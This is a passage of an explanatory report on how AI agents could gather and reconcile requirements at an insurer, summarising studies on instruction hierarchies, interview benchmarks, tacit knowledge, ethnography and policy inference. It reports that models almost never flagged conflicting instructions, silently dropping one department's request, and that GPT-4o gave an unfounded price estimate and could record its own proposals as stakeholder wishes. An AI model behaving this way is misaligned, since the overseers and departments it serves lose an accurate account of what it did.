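Details that nobody at the insurer would think of as decisions may override even a clear ranking. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed but varied their order, the role that carried each one (such as system or user) and the label that named its source. The tasks were simple choices that code can score, such as where to save a file or how to format field names. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

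When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and its settings. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 percent. Current interfaces usually put several users' requests into one message, so if the insurer's software pastes the email from Service above the one from Fraud Control, the agent may favor Service for that reason alone. This is an extrapolation, because Laddha and colleagues tested a user's line against a saved note rather than requests from two departments, but the insurer can check it by reversing the order of the emails and seeing whether the answer changes.

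Developers normally put the company's policy in the system message, but this did not reliably protect it. When later lines conflicted with a policy sent first in the system message, the Qwen models followed the policy at most 42 percent of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were trained to rank system instructions highest, followed it 63 and 76 percent of the time. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy less often in the system message than when the same labeled text came first as a user message. However, the system message also contains the tool descriptions, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the message's role.

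Stating the ranking explicitly helped, especially when the models reasoned before answering. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models to follow the one with the lower number. Qwen3.5-27B did best, obeying this rule in 98.5 percent of the replies that followed one instruction or the other. If replies that followed neither count as failures, its rate falls to 87 percent. The instructions were short and artificial, and the study did not cover the leading closed models, so the exact rates may not carry over to an agent the insurer would buy.

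The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. At most 2.9 percent of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged it or hedged. For an agent meant to find out what an organization wants, failing to report a conflict is worse than choosing the wrong side, because Fraud Control would not learn that the agent had dropped its request and the directors would not learn that two departments disagree.

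### Moving the rules into code

If models follow a ranking unreliably, software around the model can enforce it. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built such a system and tested it on the instruction and access scenarios of Muses-Bench. It handles a request in four steps:

1. Ordinary code looks up what each user may see and how much authority each has, before any model runs.
2. A model drafts a plan for each user, such as granting a request or declining it and offering something else. It may not change the permissions or the ranking.
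3. Separate model calls write the replies, one per user, and none of them sees another user's conversation.
4. Ordinary code checks each reply. It replaces any reply that would reveal protected text to the wrong person, and it returns replies that break a stated instruction for another attempt.

Fan and colleagues compared this approach with having a single model handle everyone, and repeated the comparison with four different models. The approach scored 100 percent on privacy with all four. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the final check searches for the same protected text that the test counts as a leak. The check doesn't protect information missing from the list of protected text.

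The gains in usefulness are more informative. With DeepSeek's model, the share of authorized users who got what they asked for rose from 60 to 99 percent. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, it rose from 26 to 59 percent. The small model's accuracy also rose from 31 to 78 percent on conflicting instructions and from 42 to 91 percent on compatible ones. On compatible instructions, it had already reached 83 percent before the code sent any replies back for correction, so most of that gain came from the earlier steps, probably because the model dealt with only one person in each call.

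In the access tests with DeepSeek's model, the system used about five times as much text and eight times as many model calls. It took slightly less time because the calls for different users ran in parallel.

The insurer's bigger task is entering the information the code needs, which includes each person's authority level, the list of people who may see each resource and the list of protected text. Fan and colleagues note that their simulated users leave out ambiguous delegation and informal authority, which are hard to reproduce artificially. But these cause most of the trouble at the insurer. Code can enforce Fraud Control's decision on proof of purchase only after someone has established that the decision belongs to Fraud Control.

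Separating users completely can also make elicitation harder, because a call that receives only Service's messages can't detect that Service and Fraud Control mean different things by "documented". Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they filtered all lower-ranking requests out of the model's input. Accuracy rose 15 points for GPT-4o-mini but fell 5 for Qwen3-30B, and they suggest that filtering can remove context the model needs. An agent that enforces permissions this way still needs some component that compares what the departments say.

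### Does ranking people entrench power?

In Muses-Bench, authority levels from 1 to 10 follow job rank, with executives at the top. If companies copied this, an agent would side with senior people in every conflict, quickly and without anyone noticing. A claims handler who knows that a rule rejects honest customers can argue with her manager today and sometimes wins, but she might fail to persuade an agent that gives her a 3 and her manager an 8.

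Yang and colleagues acknowledge the danger but reply that the hierarchy is a parameter of the benchmark, not a recommendation. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on who owns a task, who has delegated what and who has consented. Users should also be able to contest the agent's decisions.

One experiment tested whether models could follow a ranking of authority that ignores seniority. The most junior job title had the highest authority, and the models were told that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 7 points lower, which suggests that it partly relied on titles even when instructed not to.

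The reply is reasonable, and the test shows that models don't have to favor the boss. But senior managers would usually write the explicit policy, and they could assign ownership of every important decision to themselves. An auditor would then find that the agent had followed the policy perfectly. The right to contest a decision also does little for people who don't know the agent made one, so the agent would have to tell the handler that it had set her request aside, and on whose authority. Customers who lose their receipts are in an even weaker position, because they don't use the agent and have nobody to complain to until the insurer rejects their claim.

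## How well do AI agents interview people about their needs?

Once the insurer's agent knows whom the claims rules affect and who may approve them, it has to find out what these people want. Analysts mostly do this through interviews, starting from a stakeholder's rough request and asking questions until the description is detailed enough to build from. Most analysts prepare some questions but depart from them when an answer raises something new. Afterwards they write up the answers and combine them with those from other interviews.

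### Probing, clarifying and common mistakes

Suppose a claims handler tells the agent, "I pay if the claim looks normal." To prevent misunderstandings like the one over "improved" trash collection, the agent can ask a clarifying question about something the handler said, such as "What makes a claim look normal?" To find gaps, it can ask a probing question about something the handler hasn't mentioned, such as "What do you do when a customer has no receipt?"

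A probing question has to be specific. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete business requests, gives no credit for questions like "anything special about the data?" because a cooperative client would only reply by asking what the agent wants to know.

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) lists 14 common interviewer mistakes compiled from earlier research. Five are failures to follow up on unclear answers, contradictory answers, alternatives, unstated assumptions and tacit knowledge. The other nine concern wording, such as using jargon, asking about several requirements at once, or asking the stakeholder to design the solution. An interviewer makes the last of these mistakes by asking the head of Service, "What threshold should trigger a check?" The interviewer could ask about the underlying need instead, with a question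 like "What happens when a customer has to wait a week?"

Shen and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could write follow-up questions as well as people. Four trained students with industry experience held 14 short interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. For 20 moments in these interviews, one group of 64 people rated the question the student asked, and another group of 64 rated one GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o averaged 0.2 points higher on six-point scales for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but this difference could be due to chance.

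In another experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions meant to avoid one particular mistake. Raters thought GPT-4o avoided it better in 87 of 128 comparisons. GPT-4o clearly did better, but it was compared with only one analyst, and the raters didn't see how people would answer the questions. But when GPT-4o tried to avoid all 14 mistakes at once, only 1 of 30 questions succeeded by its own grading.

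### Whole interviews with people

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 complete interviews with students who played the client of a software project, either a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts. Some interviews used a three-sentence prompt that told the model to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions, and others used a detailed interview guide. With the short prompt, the model fully elicited 61 percent of the requirements in the scenarios and partly elicited another 13 percent. The detailed guide did not significantly change how many requirements the model elicited, but it reduced some mistakes.

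The comparison with human interviewers covers only mistakes. The students' ratings of GPT-4o were similar to ratings from an earlier study of 18 interviews conducted by trained students. Nobody counted how many requirements those interviewers found, so the 74 percent total doesn't show whether the model did better or worse than a person would have.

Some of the transcripts are worrying. In one, the model gave a price estimate for the project without any basis. In another, an interviewee wasn't sure how customers should make a booking and asked for help, and the model laid out a booking process step by step. A salon owner may welcome that help, but if the head of Service agreed to a claims rule that the agent had suggested in this way, the agent might record its own proposal as something the department already wanted.

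Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers directly in *Can AI interview?*, although the interviews were not about requirements. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI interviewer or a trained but inexperienced human one. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time, and its interviewees wrote roughly 65 percent more text. More text may not mean more useful information, and only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a report on using an AI interviewer in two research projects, recommends the method only as a complement, for short, focused interviews where little is at stake.

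### A test with hidden requirements

Interviews with people are too slow to repeat for every new model. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) introduced an automated test built on 101 website projects. Each project has a complete description and a short opening request, such as one for a website for searching stocks and generating reports. The request leaves out about six details, called hidden requirements, which concern interaction (what users can do), content (what the site shows) or style (how it looks).

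A language model plays the client. It knows the hidden requirements but reveals one only in answer to a relevant question. The interviewer may ask one question per turn, for up to 20 turns, and decides when to stop. A second model judges which hidden requirements each question uncovers. The main score is the share recovered,

$$\text{IRE} = \frac{|\hat{R}|}{|R|}$$

where $R$ is the set of hidden requirements and $\hat{R}$ the set of those the interviewer elicited. Another score rewards asking useful questions early:

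$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of hidden requirements, and $h_i$ is 1 if question $i$ uncovers a new requirement and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the stock website has six hidden requirements. An agent asks four questions, and the second and fourth each uncover one requirement. Its recovery score is 2/6, or 0.33, and its timing score is $1.06/2.56$, or 0.41. If the first two questions had been the useful ones, the timing score would have been 0.64. The timing score means little without the recovery score, because an agent that asked one useful question and then stopped would get a perfect timing score while missing five of the six requirements.

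Jin and colleagues tested seven models. DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest at recovering requirements (0.32), while GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.08. Several models stopped too soon. Qwen3 235B, for example, asked about four questions per project, too few to uncover six requirements one at a time. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its 20 turns but still recovered little. Letting the models reason before each question improved every timing score but lowered recovery for four of the seven.

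Every model recovered about 1 percent or less of the style requirements. The models asked few clarifying questions, and these uncovered hidden requirements less often than probing questions did. This lower rate is a poor measure of their value, because the test gives no credit for preventing a misunderstanding.

### Better instructions and newer models

These low scores partly reflect how little guidance the models had. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, May 2026), by much the same team, describes an interviewer called OntoAgent that works from a checklist. A model first builds the checklist by reading sample website descriptions and organizing the details into a tree, with "sorting rules" under "search", for example. During the interview, OntoAgent asks about the most relevant item it hasn't yet covered, reorders the rest after each answer and drops branches that the client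 rejects.

The table shows the percentage of hidden requirements that each method recovered. The two prompts in the middle rows come from the 2025 studies of whole interviews and follow-up questions.

| Method | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction to ask or stop | 13 | 19 | 13 | under 1 |
| Three-sentence interviewer prompt | 39 | 59 | 51 | 9 |
| Prompt naming a mistake to avoid | 52 | 70 | 65 | 17 |
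| OntoAgent | 69 | 74 | 64 | 55 |

Three sentences of instruction tripled the recovery rate, so the basic score understated what the model could do. OntoAgent's lead over the better prompt comes almost entirely from style. Its checklist has the same top-level categories as the test (interaction, content and style), and its sample descriptions come from the same collection as the test projects, so the checklist was a good guide to what the test would cover. A checklist of typical insurance rules could remind the insurer's agent to ask about proof of purchase, but it would not include a private promise to Fraud Control.

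Newer models do much better on newer tests. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of a real four-month project at a large company that wanted a system to turn plain-language questions into database queries. A simulated customer started with a vague request, and 15 models tried to recover what it had left out. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 82 percent, while the open-weight models recovered between 42 and 49 percent. An automated judge decided what counted as recovered, and human reviewers agreed with it on only 71 percent of the decisions they checked. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best models and the open-weight ones is large.

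Asking well-aimed questions mattered more than asking many. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, but averaged 5.5 rounds of questions where Opus 5 averaged 9. A more detailed opening request did not consistently help. These results aren't directly comparable with those for the website projects, because here the agents could ask several questions at once and request files.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents understood the answers they got. In 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each agent questioned a simulated client and then took a quiz on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra had the best quiz score of nine models, 87.5 percent, but its software passed all the acceptance tests in only 67 of the 100 tasks. Coding errors surely caused some of the 33 failures. But small misunderstandings also add up, since an agent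 with an independent 87.5 percent chance of understanding each of five requirements would understand all five only about half the time.

The real conversations behind these tasks also suggest that one early interview may not be enough. Where clients revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69 percent of them came up in the first quarter of the recorded period, and the rest came up later. Better questions might have brought out some of them sooner.

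These tests all make clear to the agent that it should ask questions. Agents given an ordinary task ask far less often. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5 percent of information-seeking cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24 percent were about something the user had left out, and 53 percent were about something the user had already stated. An insurer that wants its agent to interview people should therefore tell it to do so.

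### Checking the written version

Agents can also lose information after the interview. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the simulated customer disclosed 4,122 facts, and 874 of them were missing from the agents' final documents. Showing stakeholders the written version gives them a chance to notice what is missing.

*Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek et al., 2026) tested how people react when a model revises requirements they have written. In the study, 26 students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment (software for writing code). GPT-4o revised all 130 requirements, using each person's background as context, and the participants compared the revisions with their originals. They typically rated the revisions clearer, easier to read and better at expressing their intent. In 43 percent of cases,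 they said the revision had added something they considered important but had not stated.

Participants found factual or logical errors in seven revisions (5 percent). The 10 more experienced participants reported six of these errors in their 50 statements (12 percent), while the other 16 participants reported one in their 80 statements. The numbers are small, but they suggest that less experienced people may overlook errors in a polished text.

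The 43 percent is also hard to interpret, because participants may have had the added detail in mind all along or may have just liked it when they read it. If GPT-4o turned a handler's "I want fewer receipt checks" into "I want fewer receipt checks for long-standing customers", the handler might approve without having thought about long-standing customers before. The agent could mark its additions and ask about each one separately, so that the handler at least knows which words are new.

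### Helping a human interviewer

The insurer might prefer to have an employee conduct the interviews with an AI system's help. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared 21 interviews by people with AI help but no interview training to 22 by people with an hour of training but no AI help. The AI system wrote the list of questions, tracked which topics the conversation had covered, and suggested follow-up questions on request.

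The AI's interview scripts scored 93 out of 100 on a checklist of good practice, against 75 for scripts written by trained interviewers. Nearly half of this gap comes from one of the nine criteria, which requires at least five topics and more than one question per topic. The trained interviewers ordered their topics better.

Interviewers with AI help also covered fewer topics than those without it, 9.6 on average against 14.5, but they asked about three times as many follow-up questions per topic and gathered a larger share of concrete requirements. The groups differed in both training and AI help, so it is unclear which caused these differences. Interviewers valued the AI's topic tracking most, and 86 percent called it useful. They used only 28 of 140 suggested follow-up questions word for word, partly because suggestions often arrived after the conversation had moved on.

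The system's choice of topics would be a problem at the insurer. It took topics from the business goals in companies' annual reports, which are official goals in Perrow's sense, and dropped any the interviewer rated unfamiliar. An employee from Service who used the system might never ask about fraud patterns, which Fraud Control knows best.

### Finding the person who knows

Even a skilled interviewer learns little from someone who doesn't know the answer. PeopleJoin, a 2025 benchmark by Harsh Jhamtani, Jacob Andreas and Benjamin Van Durme, tests whether agents can find people who do. It spreads the information for a task across a simulated organization of 2 to 20 people. One of them asks the agent a question or requests a document, and the agent has to work out which colleagues might help, message them and combine their replies.

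This resembles asking the insurer's departments for last year's fraud losses. Finance may know what was paid out and Fraud Control what was investigated, and the agent can combine their answers. But if it asks both departments how many claims to check, it may get two complete answers that conflict, and finding more people who know the subject won't resolve the conflict.

An agent can also ask each interviewee whom to talk to next, as in StakeNet's recommendation networks. The interviewer that Korn and colleagues built sometimes ended with this question but tended to skip it when the interviewee seemed bored or short of time. At the insurer, such an agent might skip the question with a busy claims handler who would have mentioned the manager of the outside call center.

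### Simulated stakeholders

If real people are busy, the agent could interview simulated users instead. *Elicitron* (2024), from the software company Autodesk, describes a system that generates many different simulated users, has each one describe using a product step by step, and then interviews them about their difficulties. The system identified more latent needs (needs that users have but don't usually express) than conventional interviews with people did.

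A longer list of needs is useful for preparing an interview. Simulated users can supply many candidates for the X in Easterbrook's question "Do you assume X?" For example, one simulated claimant might have lost a suitcase with all the receipts in it. The agent could then ask the handlers how often this happens, because the need is only a guess until somebody confirms it.

Simulated stakeholders are much less useful for finding out what an organization disagrees about. A model playing the head of Fraud Control will probably argue for more checks, because fraud departments usually do. Unless somebody supplies them, it lacks facts such as the promise covering every claim above 300 euros and whether this particular head would accept checks on 12 percent of claims. It could also produce a convincing quarrel between Service and Fraud Control at a company where the two settled the matter years ago.

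Benchmarks instead give simulated people a list of facts to reveal, but the simulated people can still stray from it. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of the simulated users' answers added details absent from the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. The simulated client in the website test was more reliable. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with people and compared what the simulated client revealed with what the original interviewees had revealed. Agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those interviews used the same salon and ski scenarios, with the same number of each, as the 33 student interviews from 2025, so the "real users" were probably students playing a part.

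Real stakeholders can also be harder to interview than cooperative simulated clients. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of how agents clarify software requests, found that models did noticeably worse when simulated users gave vague answers or changed their requirements partway through.

For an organization, though, the main limit is that the recovery formula divides by the number of requirements in $R$. That works when one client has one consistent list. But the head of Service might have "pay without checking" on her list, and the head of Fraud Control "check before paying" on his. An agent that recovered both lists in full would get a perfect score for each interview without establishing what the insurer's rule should be. A test designer could merge the lists into one, but would have to settle the dispute to do it.

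The database project comes closer to real conditions because its customer had left six decisions open, and the agents were supposed to record them as open instead of guessing. In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol asked when timing should start and stop when measuring the system's speed. The simulated customer said this was unclear, and the model recorded it as undecided. At the insurer, however, Service and Fraud Control may each have already decided, so an agent that interviews only one of them would record the requirement as settled even if the other disagrees.

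## How can an agent learn needs that nobody states?

An agent that interviews every department can still miss needs that none of them mention. When a long-standing customer loses a suitcase and has no receipt, the insurer's claims handlers usually pay anyway, a habit that appears in no manual. But if the agent asks them what happens without a receipt, they recite the written rule, which is to reject the claim.

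### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit" to knowledge that people can't put into words, observing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how.

Requirements engineers use the term more broadly. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) uses "tacit knowledge" to mean anything a customer knows but does not pass on to the analyst, for whatever reason. *Unknown knowns* (2011) gives four possible reasons. A claims handler might hide the habit because it breaks the rules, think it too obvious to mention, try and fail to explain which customers she trusts, or never have noticed that she treats them differently.

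Leaving things unsaid is usually harmless. *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* (Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, 2013) points out that it saves people from explaining everything, as long as they share the missing background. The handlers share that background with each other, but not with the agent.

Gervasi and colleagues also developed a framework that *Requirements Elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) uses to sort needs by how well people know them. The framework classifies a piece of knowledge by whether it is relevant to the project and whether the stakeholder has access to it, could express it, and has done so. The result is a grid of four cases, shown here with examples from the insurer.

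| Case | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A stakeholder has said it and the agent has understood | Claims need a receipt |
| Known unknown | The agent knows that something is missing | Some claims go to a supervisor, but the agent doesn't know which |
| Unknown known | A stakeholder knows it, but the agent doesn't know there is anything to ask | Handlers pay long-standing customers without receipts |
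| Unknown unknown | Nobody in the project knows it | A new law on electronic receipts that nobody at the insurer has read |

A direct question can settle a known unknown. For unknown knowns, Sutcliffe and Sawyer see limited potential in workshops and prototypes. They see more in open-ended questions and in lucky discoveries made while watching people work or talking through scenarios.

An analyst's confusion during an interview can also be a clue to an unstated need. Ferrari and colleagues held 34 simulated interviews with software engineers and with experts in fields such as art history and medicine, and collected 232 remarks that the analyst found ambiguous. One physician, for example, wanted software to reduce unnecessary visits to skin specialists, but then described family doctors prescribing the wrong drugs. When the analyst pointed out the mismatch, the physician hesitated for ten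 seconds and then named a different main goal, helping family doctors recognize severe disease.

Ferrari and colleagues found that clearing up an ambiguity brought out new knowledge in more than 90 percent of cases. They present this figure as an illustration, since they judged the cases themselves. The technique can miss needs in two ways. An analyst who misunderstands a remark in a way that makes sense will not notice anything odd, and if a handler never mentions long-standing customers, the agent has no ambiguous remark about them to clear up.

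Experts' skills are even harder to draw out. As part of a project on early signs of dementia, *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed techniques such as asking experts to sort cards labelled with concepts into groups. These techniques can help when experts were asked the wrong question or underrated what they knew, but none is sure to work when experts cannot put their knowledge into words. But such knowledge often shows in what experts do, and a skilled observer can notice this and ask about it.

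### Watching air traffic controllers

Ethnography means studying work by watching it and taking part in it where it happens. Its best-known use in requirements engineering began around 1990 at Lancaster University, where three sociologists and a group of software engineers studied British air traffic control together. *From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) is the sociologists' account, and *Cooperative Systems Design* (Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues, 1994) is the engineers'.

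The controllers they watched handled aircraft passing through British airspace, rather than takeoffs and landings. A team of five managed each sector. Their radar showed the aircraft's current positions, but not where they would be in a few minutes. For that, the controllers used paper flight strips, each printed with one aircraft's route, height and expected times. A strip came off the printer 40 minutes before the aircraft reached the sector. Controllers placed it in a rack, moved it as the situation changed, and wrote every instruction to the pilot on it.

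The sociologists' observations suggested that handling the strips was part of how controllers kept aircraft apart. Finding the right place for a new strip made a controller look at it and at the strips around it, which helped build a mental picture of the traffic. If a computer had inserted the strip, the controller would have had to search the display for what had changed, and might have missed it. To a programmer, though, sorting strips looks like clerical work that a computer should take over. Sommerville and colleagues note that most designers would have automated it, and that this would have been easy to build.

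The strips also let people check each other's work. As assistants put each one in a holder whose color showed the aircraft's heading, they noticed errors, such as a familiar flight number with the wrong destination. Sending the data straight to a screen would have removed that check. Supervisors walking past the racks could tell at a glance who needed help. Letting users customize their displays, as software designers commonly do, would have made the displays harder for colleagues to read.

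In a later paper, *Social analysis in the requirements engineering process*, Viller and Sommerville mention another practice that differed from the documented procedures. Controllers sometimes deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting paths to solve an immediate problem, then moved them back to safe routes. Software that refused every instruction leading to a conflict would have prevented this.

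The study alternated between fieldwork and meetings in which the engineers questioned the ethnographer about what he had seen. In the resulting prototype, controllers still positioned each strip by hand, though on a screen. The computer colored the strip's border and checked the flight data for inconsistencies, but an assistant still handed the strip over. Controllers could switch between full and shortened strips but could not otherwise change the display.

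Controllers reacted well to the prototype, although they had mostly been unhappy with earlier attempts at automation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the prototype had no radar simulator and Sommerville and colleagues report no comparison with a version that sorted the strips automatically. The controllers also still had to be asked what they needed, even after they had been observed. The ethnographer stood in for them in early tests and found only minor problems, but the controllers later found major defects. The ethnographer probably missed these because he or she had watched the job without being trained to do it.

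### From observations to requirements

Programmers can't work out what to build from an ethnographer's notes alone. The Lancaster sociologists found it hard to say which requirements were critical, because they saw the controllers' work as a whole that made little sense in pieces. Their notes were also hard for anyone else to use. Viller and Sommerville show that the observer explained each step in early entries but later recorded little more than radio calls in the controllers' jargon. By then the observer had learned the job and, like the controllers, no longer spelled out what seemed obvious.

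Viller and Sommerville developed a method called Coherence so that requirements engineers without training in sociology could do this kind of analysis. It directs their attention to three aspects of work:

- Distributed coordination is how people divide the work and fit their tasks together. One question is how clear the boundaries are between one person's responsibilities and another's.
- Plans and procedures covers how official instructions work in practice, including how they fail and when people get around them.
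- Awareness of work is how people know what their colleagues are doing, for example because they can see each other's desks.

The engineer also considers four concerns that apply to all three: paperwork and computer work, skill and local knowledge, the organization of space and time, and how people remember how to do their work. The engineer drops any concern that proves irrelevant. For each of the others, the engineer describes what people do and why it matters, then writes a requirement that preserves the purpose without necessarily copying the method.

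For example, controllers raised a strip slightly in its rack to show that the flight was unusual. The resulting requirement is that the system "shall provide a facility to mark exceptional or non-standard flights," with no mention of raising anything. Controllers also wrote on strips in different colors according to their role, which became a requirement that the system identify who made each annotation.

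The questions about procedures would suit the insurer's agent well. A handler may find "When do you get around the receipt rule?" easier to answer than "Do you follow the receipt rule?" because the first question assumes that exceptions exist. But Coherence was largely untested when Viller and Sommerville described it, since nobody else had used it in a real project.

The most obvious limit of ethnography is that it takes a long time. Social researchers may spend months or years on a study, and few software projects can wait that long. The Lancaster group later used short, focused visits with meetings in between, an approach they called "quick and dirty" ethnography, and reported that they soon learned less from additional time in the field. Even so, observation still takes many hours. *Knowns and unknowns* describes a project at DNV, a maritime services company, that took more than 80 hours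 of observation and nine interviews. The researchers thought the time was well spent because it uncovered essential information.

Ethnography also suits some kinds of work better than others. It worked well in control rooms, where people sit together and pursue a shared goal. Sommerville and colleagues found it less useful for studying software designers, whose work is more loosely structured. It may also be less useful in an office of claims handlers, who each work on their own files.

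Observation can also create a bias toward current practice. Suppose handlers often phone customers about missing details. An observer would rightly record that these calls prevent mistaken rejections, and might recommend keeping them. But if customers leave out details because the form is confusing, a better form could make most of the calls unnecessary. Sommerville and colleagues acknowledge that ethnography can show why an activity matters, but usually not how a new system should support it.

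### What an agent can observe

Much of the work in the claims office leaves records that an AI agent can read, though it can't sit in the office and watch. If the agent drafts rejection letters and handlers keep changing them to approvals, their edits show where practice departs from the rule. Messages show whom handlers ask when they are unsure. Many support tickets may describe the same workaround. Past decisions show which claims the insurer paid. An agent can read years of such records from every office, which no ethnographer could do.

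An agent that relies on documents would still miss a good deal. A handler may decide after hearing a customer's voice on the phone, while the file records only "approved." *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, a position paper on AI in manufacturing companies by Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), observes that company documents rarely let an AI system trace the reasons for a decision, and warns that written knowledge can differ greatly from what people do.

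Some companies write down their institutional knowledge specifically for agents. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo did this with 87 "skills," short packages of instructions on how to do a task, which tools to use and which rules apply. Some include a script that checks the result. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. The estimate covers software development, where many conventions are easy to state.

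The evidence on simpler instruction files is mixed. Bakal cites one finding that they cut an agent's running time by 28 percent, and another, by Gloaguen and colleagues, that they lowered its success rate and raised its costs by over 20 percent. Whatever the format, people can only write down habits they know about. If the insurer's managers wrote a skill for small claims, they would probably require a receipt for every claim.

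### Inferring a policy from past decisions

Past decisions can reveal a habit that nobody has described. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses such decisions to test whether a language model weighs information the way an organization does. The method comes from psychology, where researchers have long used it to study the judgment of doctors and other experts.

It treats each case as a list of cues, such as whether a claim has a receipt. For the insurer, a statistical technique called logistic regression would then look for the weights that best predict the handlers' decisions:

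$$P(\text{pay}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 C_1 + \beta_2 C_2 + \dots + \beta_n C_n)$$

Here $C_i$ is the value of cue $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its weight. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the starting point, and $\sigma$ again turns the total into a probability. A cue with a positive weight makes payment more likely. Weller and Barkett put all cues on a common scale so the weights are comparable. They also use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so a few odd cases don't distort the result.

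They then have a language model decide the same cases and fit a second set of weights to its decisions. To compare the two sets, they use cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i\,\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \beta_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \gamma_i^2}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the organization's weight for cue $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the model's. The numerator multiplies the two weights for each cue and adds the results. The denominator divides this sum by the overall size of each set of weights, so only the relative weights matter. A score of 1 means the two weigh the cues in the same proportions, 0 means their weights are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

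Suppose the insurer's cues are a receipt, an amount above 300 euros, and ten years or more as a customer. The handlers' weights are 1, −1 and 2, and the agent's are 2, −1 and 0. The score is

$$\frac{(1)(2) + (-1)(-1) + (2)(0)}{\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.55$$

The agent ignores the cue that matters most to the handlers. A check of its decisions might not show this, because long-standing customers usually have receipts and the agent would pay their claims too. The difference would appear only when a long-standing customer had lost the receipt.

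### A thousand human rights rulings

Weller and Barkett first applied the method to 1,000 European Court of Human Rights rulings on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no features, such as delays or access to a lawyer. The weights fitted to the rulings captured only part of the court's reasoning. They ranked a case with a violation above one without about 71 percent of the time.

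Ten language models then decided the same cases from the coded features. Their similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither price nor general benchmark results explained the differences. Models that weighed the features more like the court also reached its verdict more often (correlation 0.85).

The researchers next told the models the court's policy, describing each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Eight of the ten then resembled the court more closely, though the gain was statistically significant for only three. GPT-5.4-nano improved most, from −0.21 to about 0.70. Models that already resembled the court had little room to improve.

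In a third condition, the models were told how their own weights differed from the court's and had to correct themselves. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this worked about as well as the description, but the score for Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at 0.84, fell by 0.35. Telling an agent what it got wrong can therefore make a good policy worse.

These results may be too optimistic for the insurer. Weller and Barkett suggest that models do well here because the court's standards are stable and public, so the models could learn them in training. The insurer's habits won't be in any model's training data.

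### German credit decisions

Weller and Barkett's second study used a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer loans, each labeled a good or bad credit risk. They treated the labels as a bank's decisions and compared five models with the bank on 600 cases, half good and half bad.

The models' weights bore little resemblance to the bank's, with similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. Their accuracy was 44 to 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 71.5 percent for weights fitted to the bank's labels. The models' policies also differed widely from each other. DeepSeek V3.2 approved 5.5 percent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, although their accuracy differed by only about four points.

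All five models moved toward the bank's policy when they were told what it was, but none got above 0.21. Grok 4.1 Fast had been approving 37.5 percent of applicants. After it was told that this was too few compared with the bank's 70 percent, it approved 99.5 percent.

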